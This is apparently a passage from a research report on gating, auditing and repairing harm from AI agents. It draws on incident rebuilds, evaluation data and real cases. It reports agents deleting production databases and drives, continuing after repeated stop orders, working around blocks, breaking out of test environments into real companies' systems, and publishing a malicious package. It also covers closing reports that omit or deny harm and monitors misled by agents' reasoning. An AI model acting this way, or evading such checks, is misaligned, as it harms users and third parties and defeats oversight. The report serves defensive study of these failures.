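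Ray proves that recordings of an agent running without a gate are not enough to determine how it will behave with one. Two agents can act identically as long as nobody blocks them, but after a block, one may stop while the other proposes a new violation. Without the gate, they produce the same logs and the same judge error rates, yet the second agent needs more blocking to stay safe. A deployer can find out which kind of agent it has only by running it with the gate on.

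*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found that after a block, some coding agents retry the action, some look for another route and some give up. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with exact rules on simulated customer-service agents. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when refusals gave no reason, and 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions when the gate also returned the broken rule and a hint. Across all five models, agents that received reasons also more often met the missing requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm, and then completed the action properly.

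An agent that is told why an action was blocked can find a safer way to do the task. In the deployment case from *Shall We Approve?*, the agent responded to the refusal by copying the source files itself, which did the job without the damage. Anthropic likewise gives the agent the reason for a denial and tells it not to work around the block. Because the agent could ignore that instruction, the software stops it after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, and turns to the user.

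### ROGUE-AI and the rebuilt incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, Texas A&M University, 2026) tested agents on incidents reported by companies, researchers and the press, whereas AgentDojo uses attacks its designers created. The paper's system, ROGUE-AI, uses language-model agents to collect the reports, check them against the most detailed source available and rebuild the incidents offline with synthetic data. It produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents from 253 reports. Some of these incidents were attacks that researchers had only demonstrated on real products, so not every rebuild represents harm that occurred.

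A rebuild contains a task, an environment and a program that inspects the final state for harm. The agent's own account doesn't count, because agents often misreport what they have done. Nearly every rebuild also has a matched control, which lacks only the cause that the report blames. If H is that cause and h the harm, the experiment estimates

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves. A single rerun that ended badly would leave open whether the task alone was dangerous. The control tests that.

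In the Replit rebuild, the agent has to fix a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. The application's tests share a database with the live site and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This is evidence that the shared database was the hazard, but the route to the harm is partly a reconstruction, because there is no test suite in SaaStr's account of the deletion.

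The researchers ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs and 1 of 549 control runs. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. In seven rebuilds, the controls differed from the incident in more than the blamed cause, but seven is too few to account for the gap between incident and control runs.

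Wang, Alam and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, but this figure includes more than current models. The five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Another 23 reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models, and 16 more did so after the researchers revised the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The harm rates of 18% to 33% come from the original runs and are the better guide to present risk.

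Simulated environments can exaggerate harm, so the researchers also ran ten of the rebuilds in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in the same rebuild. The same models had caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 runs in the researchers' own harness, so the harness made little difference, at least for these ten incidents.

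### Which defences stopped the harm

Of the 108 rebuilds, 62 also ran with one or more defences, which the researchers took from the incident's report or from the vendor's fix. The other 46 had none. Adding up the runs of all five models gives these results:

| Kind of defence | Examples | Harmful runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | rules in the prompt, marks on untrusted text, a language model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 0% to 28% |
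| Tool-layer checks | lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 2% to 5% |
| User confirmation | a simulated user approves or refuses | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Data-flow tracking | rules based on where information came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |

With the defences in the first row, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 runs. This difference fits the earlier argument about typed instructions, since most of these defences rely on the model to comply. Results for tool-layer checks hardly varied between models.

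The rows should not be read as a ranking of the defences, because each kind was tested on a different set of incidents. The 135 runs with confirmation come from only about nine set-ups, each run three times with each of five models. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, no current model caused harm even without a defence, so some of the zeros may not be due to the defence.

Checks that match the form of an action also become less effective when the same action takes a different form. This affected the tool-layer checks most and data-flow tracking less. The researchers did not test confirmation this way.

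One comparison avoids the problem of unequal incidents because it varies only the check. Many agents load tools from outside publishers, and the user approves each tool once. In this incident, the publisher changed a tool after the user had approved it. When approval depended on the tool's name, which stayed the same, 15 of 16 runs ended in harm. When the researchers instead tied approval to a *hash* of the tool's description, a short code that changes if the description does, and checked it at every call, none of 16 runs ended in harm.

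The hash check tests whether the description is still the text that the user approved. Software can do this exactly, without judging whether a new description is malicious, so the harm belongs in the first tier. The check also blocks honest updates until the user approves them again, so the burden on users depends on how often publishers revise their tools.

### Approval by a person

Confirmation did well in ROGUE-AI partly because the simulated user approved only actions requested in the task and never got tired or distracted. Real people may be less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

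An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose live database is at risk. Even so, a real person who clicks through dozens of requests is a much weaker safeguard than the simulated person.

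By the testers' figures, human approvers miss about 86% of harmful actions. If 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, the formula gives a 58% chance of at least one harm in 100 actions, compared with 63% when nobody checks. A deployer can improve on this by asking for approval rarely and only for actions that matter, such as deleting live data. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

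Confirmation can also prevent an agent from finishing its work, although the evidence from ROGUE-AI is mixed. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks without a defence (40%) but 7 of 27 with confirmation (26%). Wang, Alam and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the prompt, or that the simulated user refused a step that the task needed. With so few runs, chance could produce a gap this large. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 with confirmation (78%) and 154 of 234 without a defence (66%). The groups with and without confirmation again contain different incidents, so neither result isolates the effect of confirmation.

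### The cost in lost work

Lost work is easier to measure when the same tasks run with and without a limit. In the customer-service test by Sankar and colleagues, agents without a gate made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed a record, while agents with one made none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate refused calls without giving a reason, and to 70.9% when it gave one. The second drop is small enough to be due to chance. The rules, such as requiring the customer's confirmation before an exchange, had been written for these tasks.

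A cruder limit blocked far more ordinary work. In a second test, the same system let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks were an exception because they rarely required changes. Agents completed 75% of them with or without the limit, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only access is therefore a good hard limit for an assistant that looks things up, but it makes one that has to book flights nearly useless.

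Limits that rest on judgement show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of agents that plan physical actions, found that task completion falls closely in line with the share of safe instructions a guard wrongly blocks. An agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard, 59.2% with a guard that wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe instructions, and 45.2% with one that wrongly blocked 26.8%. The delay from checking usually matters less. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check each step, measured a delay of about 0.6 seconds per check, or 7% of the total time on a task.

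Ordinary corporate security restrictions affect strong agents too. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 current coding agents on 89 tasks, first with free access and then under a strict policy that allowed connections only to listed sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, while its cost rose by only 21%.

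The researchers found a permitted solution for 82 of the 89 tasks, so the other seven can explain at most about 8 percentage points of any agent's loss. Much of the remaining loss came from agents that ran out of time or gave a wrong answer even though a permitted solution existed. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only when commands failed. The results when reasons were stated suggest that some of this loss is avoidable.

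For the remaining seven tasks, the policy forbade something the task required. A harm that only this policy can stop is therefore preventable in the 82 tasks but not in these seven.

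## What an audit can detect

An audit can detect a harmful action that a gate missed, or that could not be stopped without blocking too much legitimate work, if four conditions hold. The action has to leave a record, either in a log or in its effects, such as a missing table. A person or program has to review that record. The reviewer needs a standard for judging the action wrong. And the discovery has to come early enough to be useful, for instance while someone can still warn the victims or prevent a repeat, even if the damage can't be repaired.

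A weakness in any one condition limits the whole audit. Suppose nine in ten harms leave a usable record, reviewers look at nine in ten of those, recognise nine in ten of the harms they look at, and recognise nine in ten of these in time. The audit then finds 0.9⁴ of the harms in time, or about 66%. Perfect logging would raise this only to 73%.

### Rules that a log can settle

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science in which a program watches a run and reports whether it complies with a rule. Pnueli and Zaks (2006), in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers*, defined the rules for which this can work. Let σ be the finite record so far. The record settles a property P if every continuation of σ complies with P, or if every continuation breaks it. P is *monitorable* if

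for every finite σ there is a finite τ such that στ settles P.

In other words, whatever has happened so far, a verdict is still possible.

Every safety property is monitorable. If some continuation of the record would break the rule, it does so after finitely many steps, and the record up to that point proves the violation. If no continuation would break the rule, the existing record already proves compliance. Some liveness properties are monitorable too. If an agent has to file a report "at some point", the log proves compliance as soon as the agent files one. The log can never prove a violation, because the agent may still file later.

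The rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed is not monitorable. A missing confirmation may still arrive, and a later payment may never be confirmed even if all earlier ones were. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the rule monitorable, because an auditor only has to observe that the deadline was missed. The rule is still not enforceable, because enforcing it would require preventing the missed deadline.

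Some rules can be enforced but not monitored. Gates that must decide on each action at once, like Ray's, enforce only safety properties, so any rule they can enforce can also be monitored. *What Can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2012) also considers monitors that can hold actions back, such as the edit automaton. An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule, even though no finite log can settle whether an agent without the monitor would comply.

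The definition makes the auditor's task easier by allowing unlimited time to reach a verdict and by assuming a complete log and an existing written rule.

### A standard to judge by

Lovable, like Replit, sells a platform on which people build apps by describing them. In early 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education app that Lovable had showcased and found 16 flaws, six of them critical. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the main flaw was in a function meant to admit only logged-in users, which instead blocked them and admitted everyone else. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, the flaws exposed more than 18,000 user records and meant that anyone could delete accounts, change credit balances or send bulk emails without logging in.

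The flaw was visible in the code and in the app's behaviour, and the app had more than 100,000 views. But visitors rarely try to fetch other people's records while logged out. One such request is enough to test for the flaw, since the app must refuse it. A deployer who had thought of that test could also have prevented the leak by blocking publication until the app passed.

Lovable disputed its share of the blame. According to *The app that looked fine and wasn't* (2026), the company replied that it did not host the database, that it acted within minutes of a proper disclosure on February 26, and that it had not generated all of the app's code. It is therefore not certain that an agent wrote the inverted function. Khan answered that a platform cannot promote an app to so many visitors and then disclaim responsibility for it. Critics added that most users of such tools are not developers and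 are the least able to find these flaws themselves.

Professional reviewers can also apply the wrong standard. In one case, which did not involve an agent's actions, Lovable's engineers accidentally made the chats of public projects visible again. Outside researchers reported this, but CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* recounts that the reviewers who handled such reports for Lovable closed them because they thought the chats were supposed to be visible, so the exposure continued.

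Programmers usually judge code by running tests, which may not cover security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems security-related coding tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available tests but still had a security flaw. One task was to repair a program that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The code passed because the tests used only harmless input, but a security scanner flagged the call.

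Nearly half of the 170 failures were omissions, in which the agent left out a protection that the code needed. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. It may be too low even for that model, because the researchers used a scanner and a scoring formula to select the code they inspected, and the count leaves out any flaw that both missed.

### Failures that raise no alarm

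Standard monitoring software looks for crashes, error codes and slow responses. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure *silent* if it passes these checks but corrupts the result. In a service that relays requests to language models, they found that two simultaneous requests could each read the same conversation, add a turn and save it, with the second save erasing the turn added by the first. The service reported success each time. They noticed the problem only because a separate test of the model's consistency over a conversation gave unexplained low scores.

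*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in an agent system in daily use, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and analyses through chat apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 such failures, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of them.

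In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved its notes in a file that the surrounding software reserved for another purpose. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model replied with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and the software removed that code word from outgoing messages. The owner therefore saw no replies to their messages, although each component worked as designed.

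The 60-day failure affected backups because the operating system did not let scheduled jobs write to the external drive. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools Wu used. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An auditor who finds an empty log needs to know whether nothing happened or the tool lacked access.

Four of the 22 failures were fabrications. In one, a malformed character caused an error, and the error messages ended up among the notes for a nightly digest. The model used these to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system delivered it as routine news. The fluent article didn't prompt the owner to investigate, the way a visible error message would have.

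People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output as a user would, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week for this. The tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the standing checks had fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of them, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. Wu added new checks after each incident, and in 13 of the 15 cases these blocked at least half of that kind of failure from recurring. Because the checks were based on past failures, they were good at finding repeats but nearly useless against new kinds of failure.

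This evidence all comes from one system. Its own operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the failures without an independent reviewer, and Claude also drafted the paper. An owner who reads the output less carefully than Wu would find fewer failures by reading it. The count includes only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so 60 days is the longest known delay, and others may be longer. Many of the faults were in the software around the model, and the losses were mostly missing or worthless messages, so the study is better evidence about detection delay than about serious harm.

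### Monitors that fail silently

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program meant to automate the tedious work of reading every output. The program compares each day's output with five fixed patterns taken from past incidents, such as an error code in the middle of a digest. If a pattern matches, a language model reviews the text, and any problem it reports counts only if the report quotes words that appear in the text.

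In offline tests, the fixed patterns caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of four sound texts. They missed all four fabrications of a new kind, including an invented conference acceptance. The samples are tiny, but the result agrees with the review of the 15 incidents. The test did not include the language model, which might do better on new cases. But the model runs only after a pattern has matched, so in normal use it would never have received these four.

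A program that checks an agent's output by reading it can't detect failures that leave no sign in the content. Of 24 incidents that Wu labelled, 16 were of this kind, for example because a process had died or somebody had forgotten to schedule a job. A person may notice that a digest is missing, but a program that reads digests has no text to check. Such a program could fully detect only three of the other incidents and partly detect five.

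The monitor then ran live for 12 recorded days and raised no alarm. Before the trial, Wu had committed to reporting such a result as no evidence either way. That was wise, because a broken monitor also raises no alarms, and this one had broken repeatedly. Wu counted ten silent failures of the monitor itself during its development and trial:

- On its first live day, it added its findings to the report after the software had prepared the input for scoring. The report stated that the findings affected the scores, but the scores could not change.
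- Its own tests wrote invented results into its real history for about two months.
- It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound document and reported that the document broke off there.

The monitor's ordinary operation caught none of the ten. People found them by auditing its code, checking its data and reading its reports sceptically.

Wu's remedy is to test each check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. In the original system, one such deliberate fault had already failed to set off an alarm, and the investigation showed that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Deployers can test an agent's audit the same way, by planting a known bad action in the logs and seeing whether anyone reports it.

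### Logs that nobody reviewed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated machine and find hidden text. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

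These were test runs, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, but the victims were real. The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day. The evidence had therefore been in the logs for up to three months, where a short review could have found it. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

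Part of the damage was discovered quickly. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. But Anthropic learned of the upload only from its July review. A registry's discovery of a malicious package doesn't help much if the person who could stop the agent never hears of it.

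The July review was also incomplete, because the automated search used to select transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Among them was a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January and gone undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

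Employers may not know about apps that their employees build. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps. Red Access came across the items while searching on its customers' behalf for unauthorised use of AI tools.

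An exposed file is a weakness that becomes a harm only if somebody takes or misuses the data. To find out whether that happened, an employer would need access logs, which an app built outside the company's systems may not keep or share.

### The agent's own report

The easiest audit is to read the agent's closing message. ROGUE-AI (Wang et al.) compared these messages with the actual state of the environment in its rebuilt incidents. The message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs (57%) with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 (37%) with GPT-5.6-luna, so a user who relied on it alone would have missed the harm in those runs.

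The agents could have produced these figures without lying. In 164 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent never named the hazard before it acted, although in 64 of them a tool's output had already shown the hazard. An agent that has not identified a hazard is likely to report that the task went well.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the intrusions. One type, which reviews the reasoning after a run, missed the malicious package because the reasoning included a persuasive argument that the whole environment was simulated. It caught the other incidents. Monitors that check actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

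An auditor is therefore better off with records that the agent does not write, such as database rows, the bank's list of payments or the network log. The auditor also has to compare these records with the right thing. In the only rebuild in which the commercial products Codex and Claude Code caused harm, the agent copied placeholders for files stored in Apple's iCloud and then deleted the originals. The placeholders passed the user's own check, but opening a few copies would have revealed the problem, since a placeholder has no contents.

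### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Let p be the share of runs that are harmful, s the detector's *sensitivity* (the share of harmful runs that it flags) and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms would be real. A reviewer spending five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all, and someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

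Making the detector more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught every harmful run, only 0.99% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 harmless runs to about 1 in 10,500.

A second check on the flagged runs is more practical. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. But the two checks together miss about 10 of the 100 harms, while the first alone misses 5. Independence is a strong assumption when both checks read the same transcript, because an argument that misleads one model may mislead the other.

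In the first stage of its wide search, Anthropic looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. That was too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. The four known incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Claude found these incidents again, which is some evidence that it would recognise similar ones, but four incidents are too few to estimate how many it would miss, particularly of a different kind.

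False alarms are less disruptive in an audit than at a gate, because they take up a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent's work. A deployer can therefore run an audit at a more sensitive setting than a gate, as long as someone has time to follow up the alarms.

Reviewing a random sample avoids the false alarms but finds few individual harms. If 100 runs in a million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that repeats. The inverted access check in the Lovable app affected every request that went through it, so a tester needed only one logged-out request to find it. A single mistaken payment among a million runs has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

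## Harm that is found too late to undo

An audit that finds a mistaken payment has not returned the money. Discovery gives somebody a chance to act, and it can lead to five different results, each with its own requirements:

- **Stopping an act under way.** Someone has to notice before the act finishes, and needs a way to halt the agent that works without its cooperation.
- **Undoing the damage.** Whatever the repair depends on, such as a backup or a payee who still has the money, must exist and be within reach.
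- **Compensating the victim.** Someone has to know who lost what and be able to pay, and money has to be an adequate substitute.
- **Preventing a repeat.** The news has to reach a person who can change the configuration, and that person has to change it.
- **Deterring the deployer.** Somebody has to trace the harm to the deployer and make them bear its cost.

Four deletions by agents show how much these results can differ. All four belong in the first tier, because narrower permissions would have blocked them. But the owners had not set such limits, so they could only discover the deletions afterward.

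### PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted his company's production database on April 24, 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, hit a credential problem during a routine job in the test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. That volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

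Crane noticed and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, renters arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

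By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). The data presumably came from the separate off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters, which the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The data loss was therefore repairable, although Crane could not have known that over the weekend. The rental firms could not get their lost Saturday back, and at best someone could compensate them for it.

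Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway had a warning about this eleven days before the PocketOS incident, when a customer deleted the wrong volume through a software request and asked for help (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway did not extend the window to software requests until after Crane complained publicly.

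### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked hers to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox and to do nothing until she said so. According to her explanation of what went wrong, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction.

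Yue saw the deletions as they happened. Screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on until she ran to her computer and ended the processes.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to commenters, a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw as a command. Yue had typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", which apparently reached the model as ordinary text. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as newly recognised phrases. A stop button would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on a panicked user typing the right phrase.

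Wang and colleagues count more than 200 emails as irreversibly deleted. This is doubtful, because the agent's commands in the screenshots refer to trashing the emails. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days unless the user empties the trash. If the agent only trashed the emails, Yue had 30 days to recover them.

### Two Antigravity deletions

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a data loss caused by Google's coding agent Antigravity soon after its launch in November 2025. A Greek photographer identified as Tassos M was using the agent to build a program for sorting photos. He ran it in Turbo mode, in which it executes commands without asking. While clearing the project's cache, the agent deleted everything on his D: drive. Its command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he could not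 recover the files from the drive, though he had copies of most of them on another drive.

Google said it was investigating. On July 21, 2026, about eight months later, the same thing happened to another user, who described it on Google's developer forum in *CRITICAL BUG* (2026). The user had asked the agent to delete some working folders, and it started deleting from the root of the C: drive, which also held Windows. The user recovered most of the files from cloud copies, but had to reinstall the system and lost days of work.

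Both accounts come from the users themselves. Google may have added protections after the first deletion, but if so, they did not stop this command. The company and the press already knew about the first deletion, yet discovering it did not prevent a repeat. The second user asked Google to discuss compensation, while replies on the forum said that whoever gives an agent such access is responsible. If users bear the whole loss, discovery does little to deter the company that makes the agent.

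### Making harm repairable

Harm can be repaired only if someone discovers it and acts before the means of repair disappear. The system's configuration largely determines how long repair remains possible. Suppose deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours. If owners discover half of all wrongful deletions within a day, half of the rest the next day, and so on, they discover 75% in time. If each halving takes a week instead of a day, they discover only about 18% in time, and a 30-day recovery period would raise that to about 95%.

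Delayed deletion protects data only if the agent can't end the delay. An agent with full access to a mailbox, for example, may be able to empty the trash. Railway's delay is harder to bypass. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer wanted a volume deleted immediately, and Railway's support bot replied that the window "cannot be shortened", even by staff, so an agent can't talk anyone into skipping the wait. The owner still has to notice the deletion in time. *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026) explains that Railway emails a restoration link to the account holder, so an agent that also manages that person's email could hide the warning.

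Backups need the same separation. They should be stored in a different place, under an account the agent can't use, and the owner should occasionally restore one to check that it works. Even a good backup lacks whatever people added after it was made. With nightly backups, that is at most a day of data, whereas the backup PocketOS first fell back on lacked three months of data.

For payments, the owner can have the bank or the payment software hold each transfer for a day. If a person has to approve every held payment, the hold works as a gate. If the money goes out automatically unless someone objects, the hold helps only when an audit finds the mistake before the day is up. Holds make payees wait longer, so an owner might hold only large payments and those to new recipients.

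None of these measures can undo a disclosure. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The log recorded the export only after the data had left. The firm could warn its customers, but it could not erase what the recipient had learned from the records.

### What a delay costs

When an agent keeps repeating a harm, the loss grows with the detection delay. Let L be the loss each time, r the number of times a day it happens, D the detection delay in days and S the further days it takes to stop the agent. The total loss is

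L · r · (D + S)

Suppose an agent overpays 25 invoices a day by $40 each, and the owner can stop it as soon as they discover the error. If they discover it after one day, the loss is $1,000. If they discover it after 60 days, as long as the longest silent failure in Wu's records, the loss is $60,000. If suppliers refund only overpayments from the past 30 days, the owner can't recover $30,000 of that.

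Stopping an agent can also take time. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

More frequent audits reduce the delay. If an audit takes place every T days and has a chance a of recognising the fault each time, the average delay is

T · (1/a − 1/2)

If a reviewer has a 50% chance of recognizing the overpayments at each audit, weekly audits take 10.5 days on average to find them, at an average cost of $10,500. Daily audits take 1.5 days on average and reduce the cost to $1,500. The formula assumes that the chance is the same at every audit. But a reviewer who missed the error because they were checking for the wrong thing will probably miss it again.

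### Automated incident response

Software can respond faster than people. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested automated incident response on three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5: one that ran code, one that handled objects in a simulated home and one that used a web browser. After each step, the agent checks its environment against plain-language rules, for example that no copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder. If it finds a violation, it follows written repair instructions, such as deleting the copy, and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

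The code agent caused 567 incidents, and the checks detected 542 of them (96%). The researchers treated 445 of the 567 (78%) as irreversible, and the agent repaired the other 122. The 78% looks too high because it includes 118 ordinary programming bugs that someone could correct. Counting those as reversible leaves 327 irreversible incidents (58%), including deleted files and private data posted online. The researchers deliberately chose risky tasks, so neither figure is an estimate for agents in normal use.

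Even successful remediation may not restore what was lost. In the simulated home, the researchers counted 13 of 15 breakages as remediated. Their measure includes making the scene safe again, which is worthwhile but doesn't repair a broken plate.

The code agent's check took about seven seconds and ran only after the step was complete. In the PocketOS case, it would have reported the deletion without preventing it.

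The system was much better at preventing repeats. Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 code tasks three times, and the agent added or refined rules as incidents occurred. Incidents fell from 54 in the first run to 6 in the second and 0 in the third. In the simulated home, they fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks stayed the same, these results are only weak evidence of how well the system would prevent new kinds of harm. They also don't show how much legitimate work the new rules would block.

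The agents were worse at working out repairs themselves. Without the written instructions, the success rate in the simulated home fell from 92% to 81%. When the researchers had GPT-5 write the rules instead, some of its repairs were impossible, such as "restore deleted file", which only works if someone has already made a backup.

### Repairable and irreparable harms

Each harm in the second tier is marked as repairable or irreparable. It is repairable if, in the given configuration, someone can still restore what the victim lost once a realistic detection delay has passed. Otherwise it is irreparable, even if money can partly make up for it. For example, the payment that never receives its confirmation, which no gate can prevent, is a repairable harm if the payee will return the money and an irreparable one if the payee has disappeared with it.

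Irreparable harms stay in the second tier because an audit can still stop them from happening again. Suppose an agent sends a different customer's private details to the wrong person every day, in a form that no gate recognises. If an audit finds this after ten days, nobody can undo the damage to those ten customers, but if nobody found it, the agent would expose 365 customers in a year.

When a single act is catastrophic, detecting it afterwards doesn't help the first victim. A company that loses the only copy of its records may not survive long enough to benefit from preventing a repeat. For that company, an audit that finds the loss within seconds is not a control, and the label "detectable" makes the harm sound more manageable than it is. Other companies may still benefit from the discovery, as Railway's other customers did.

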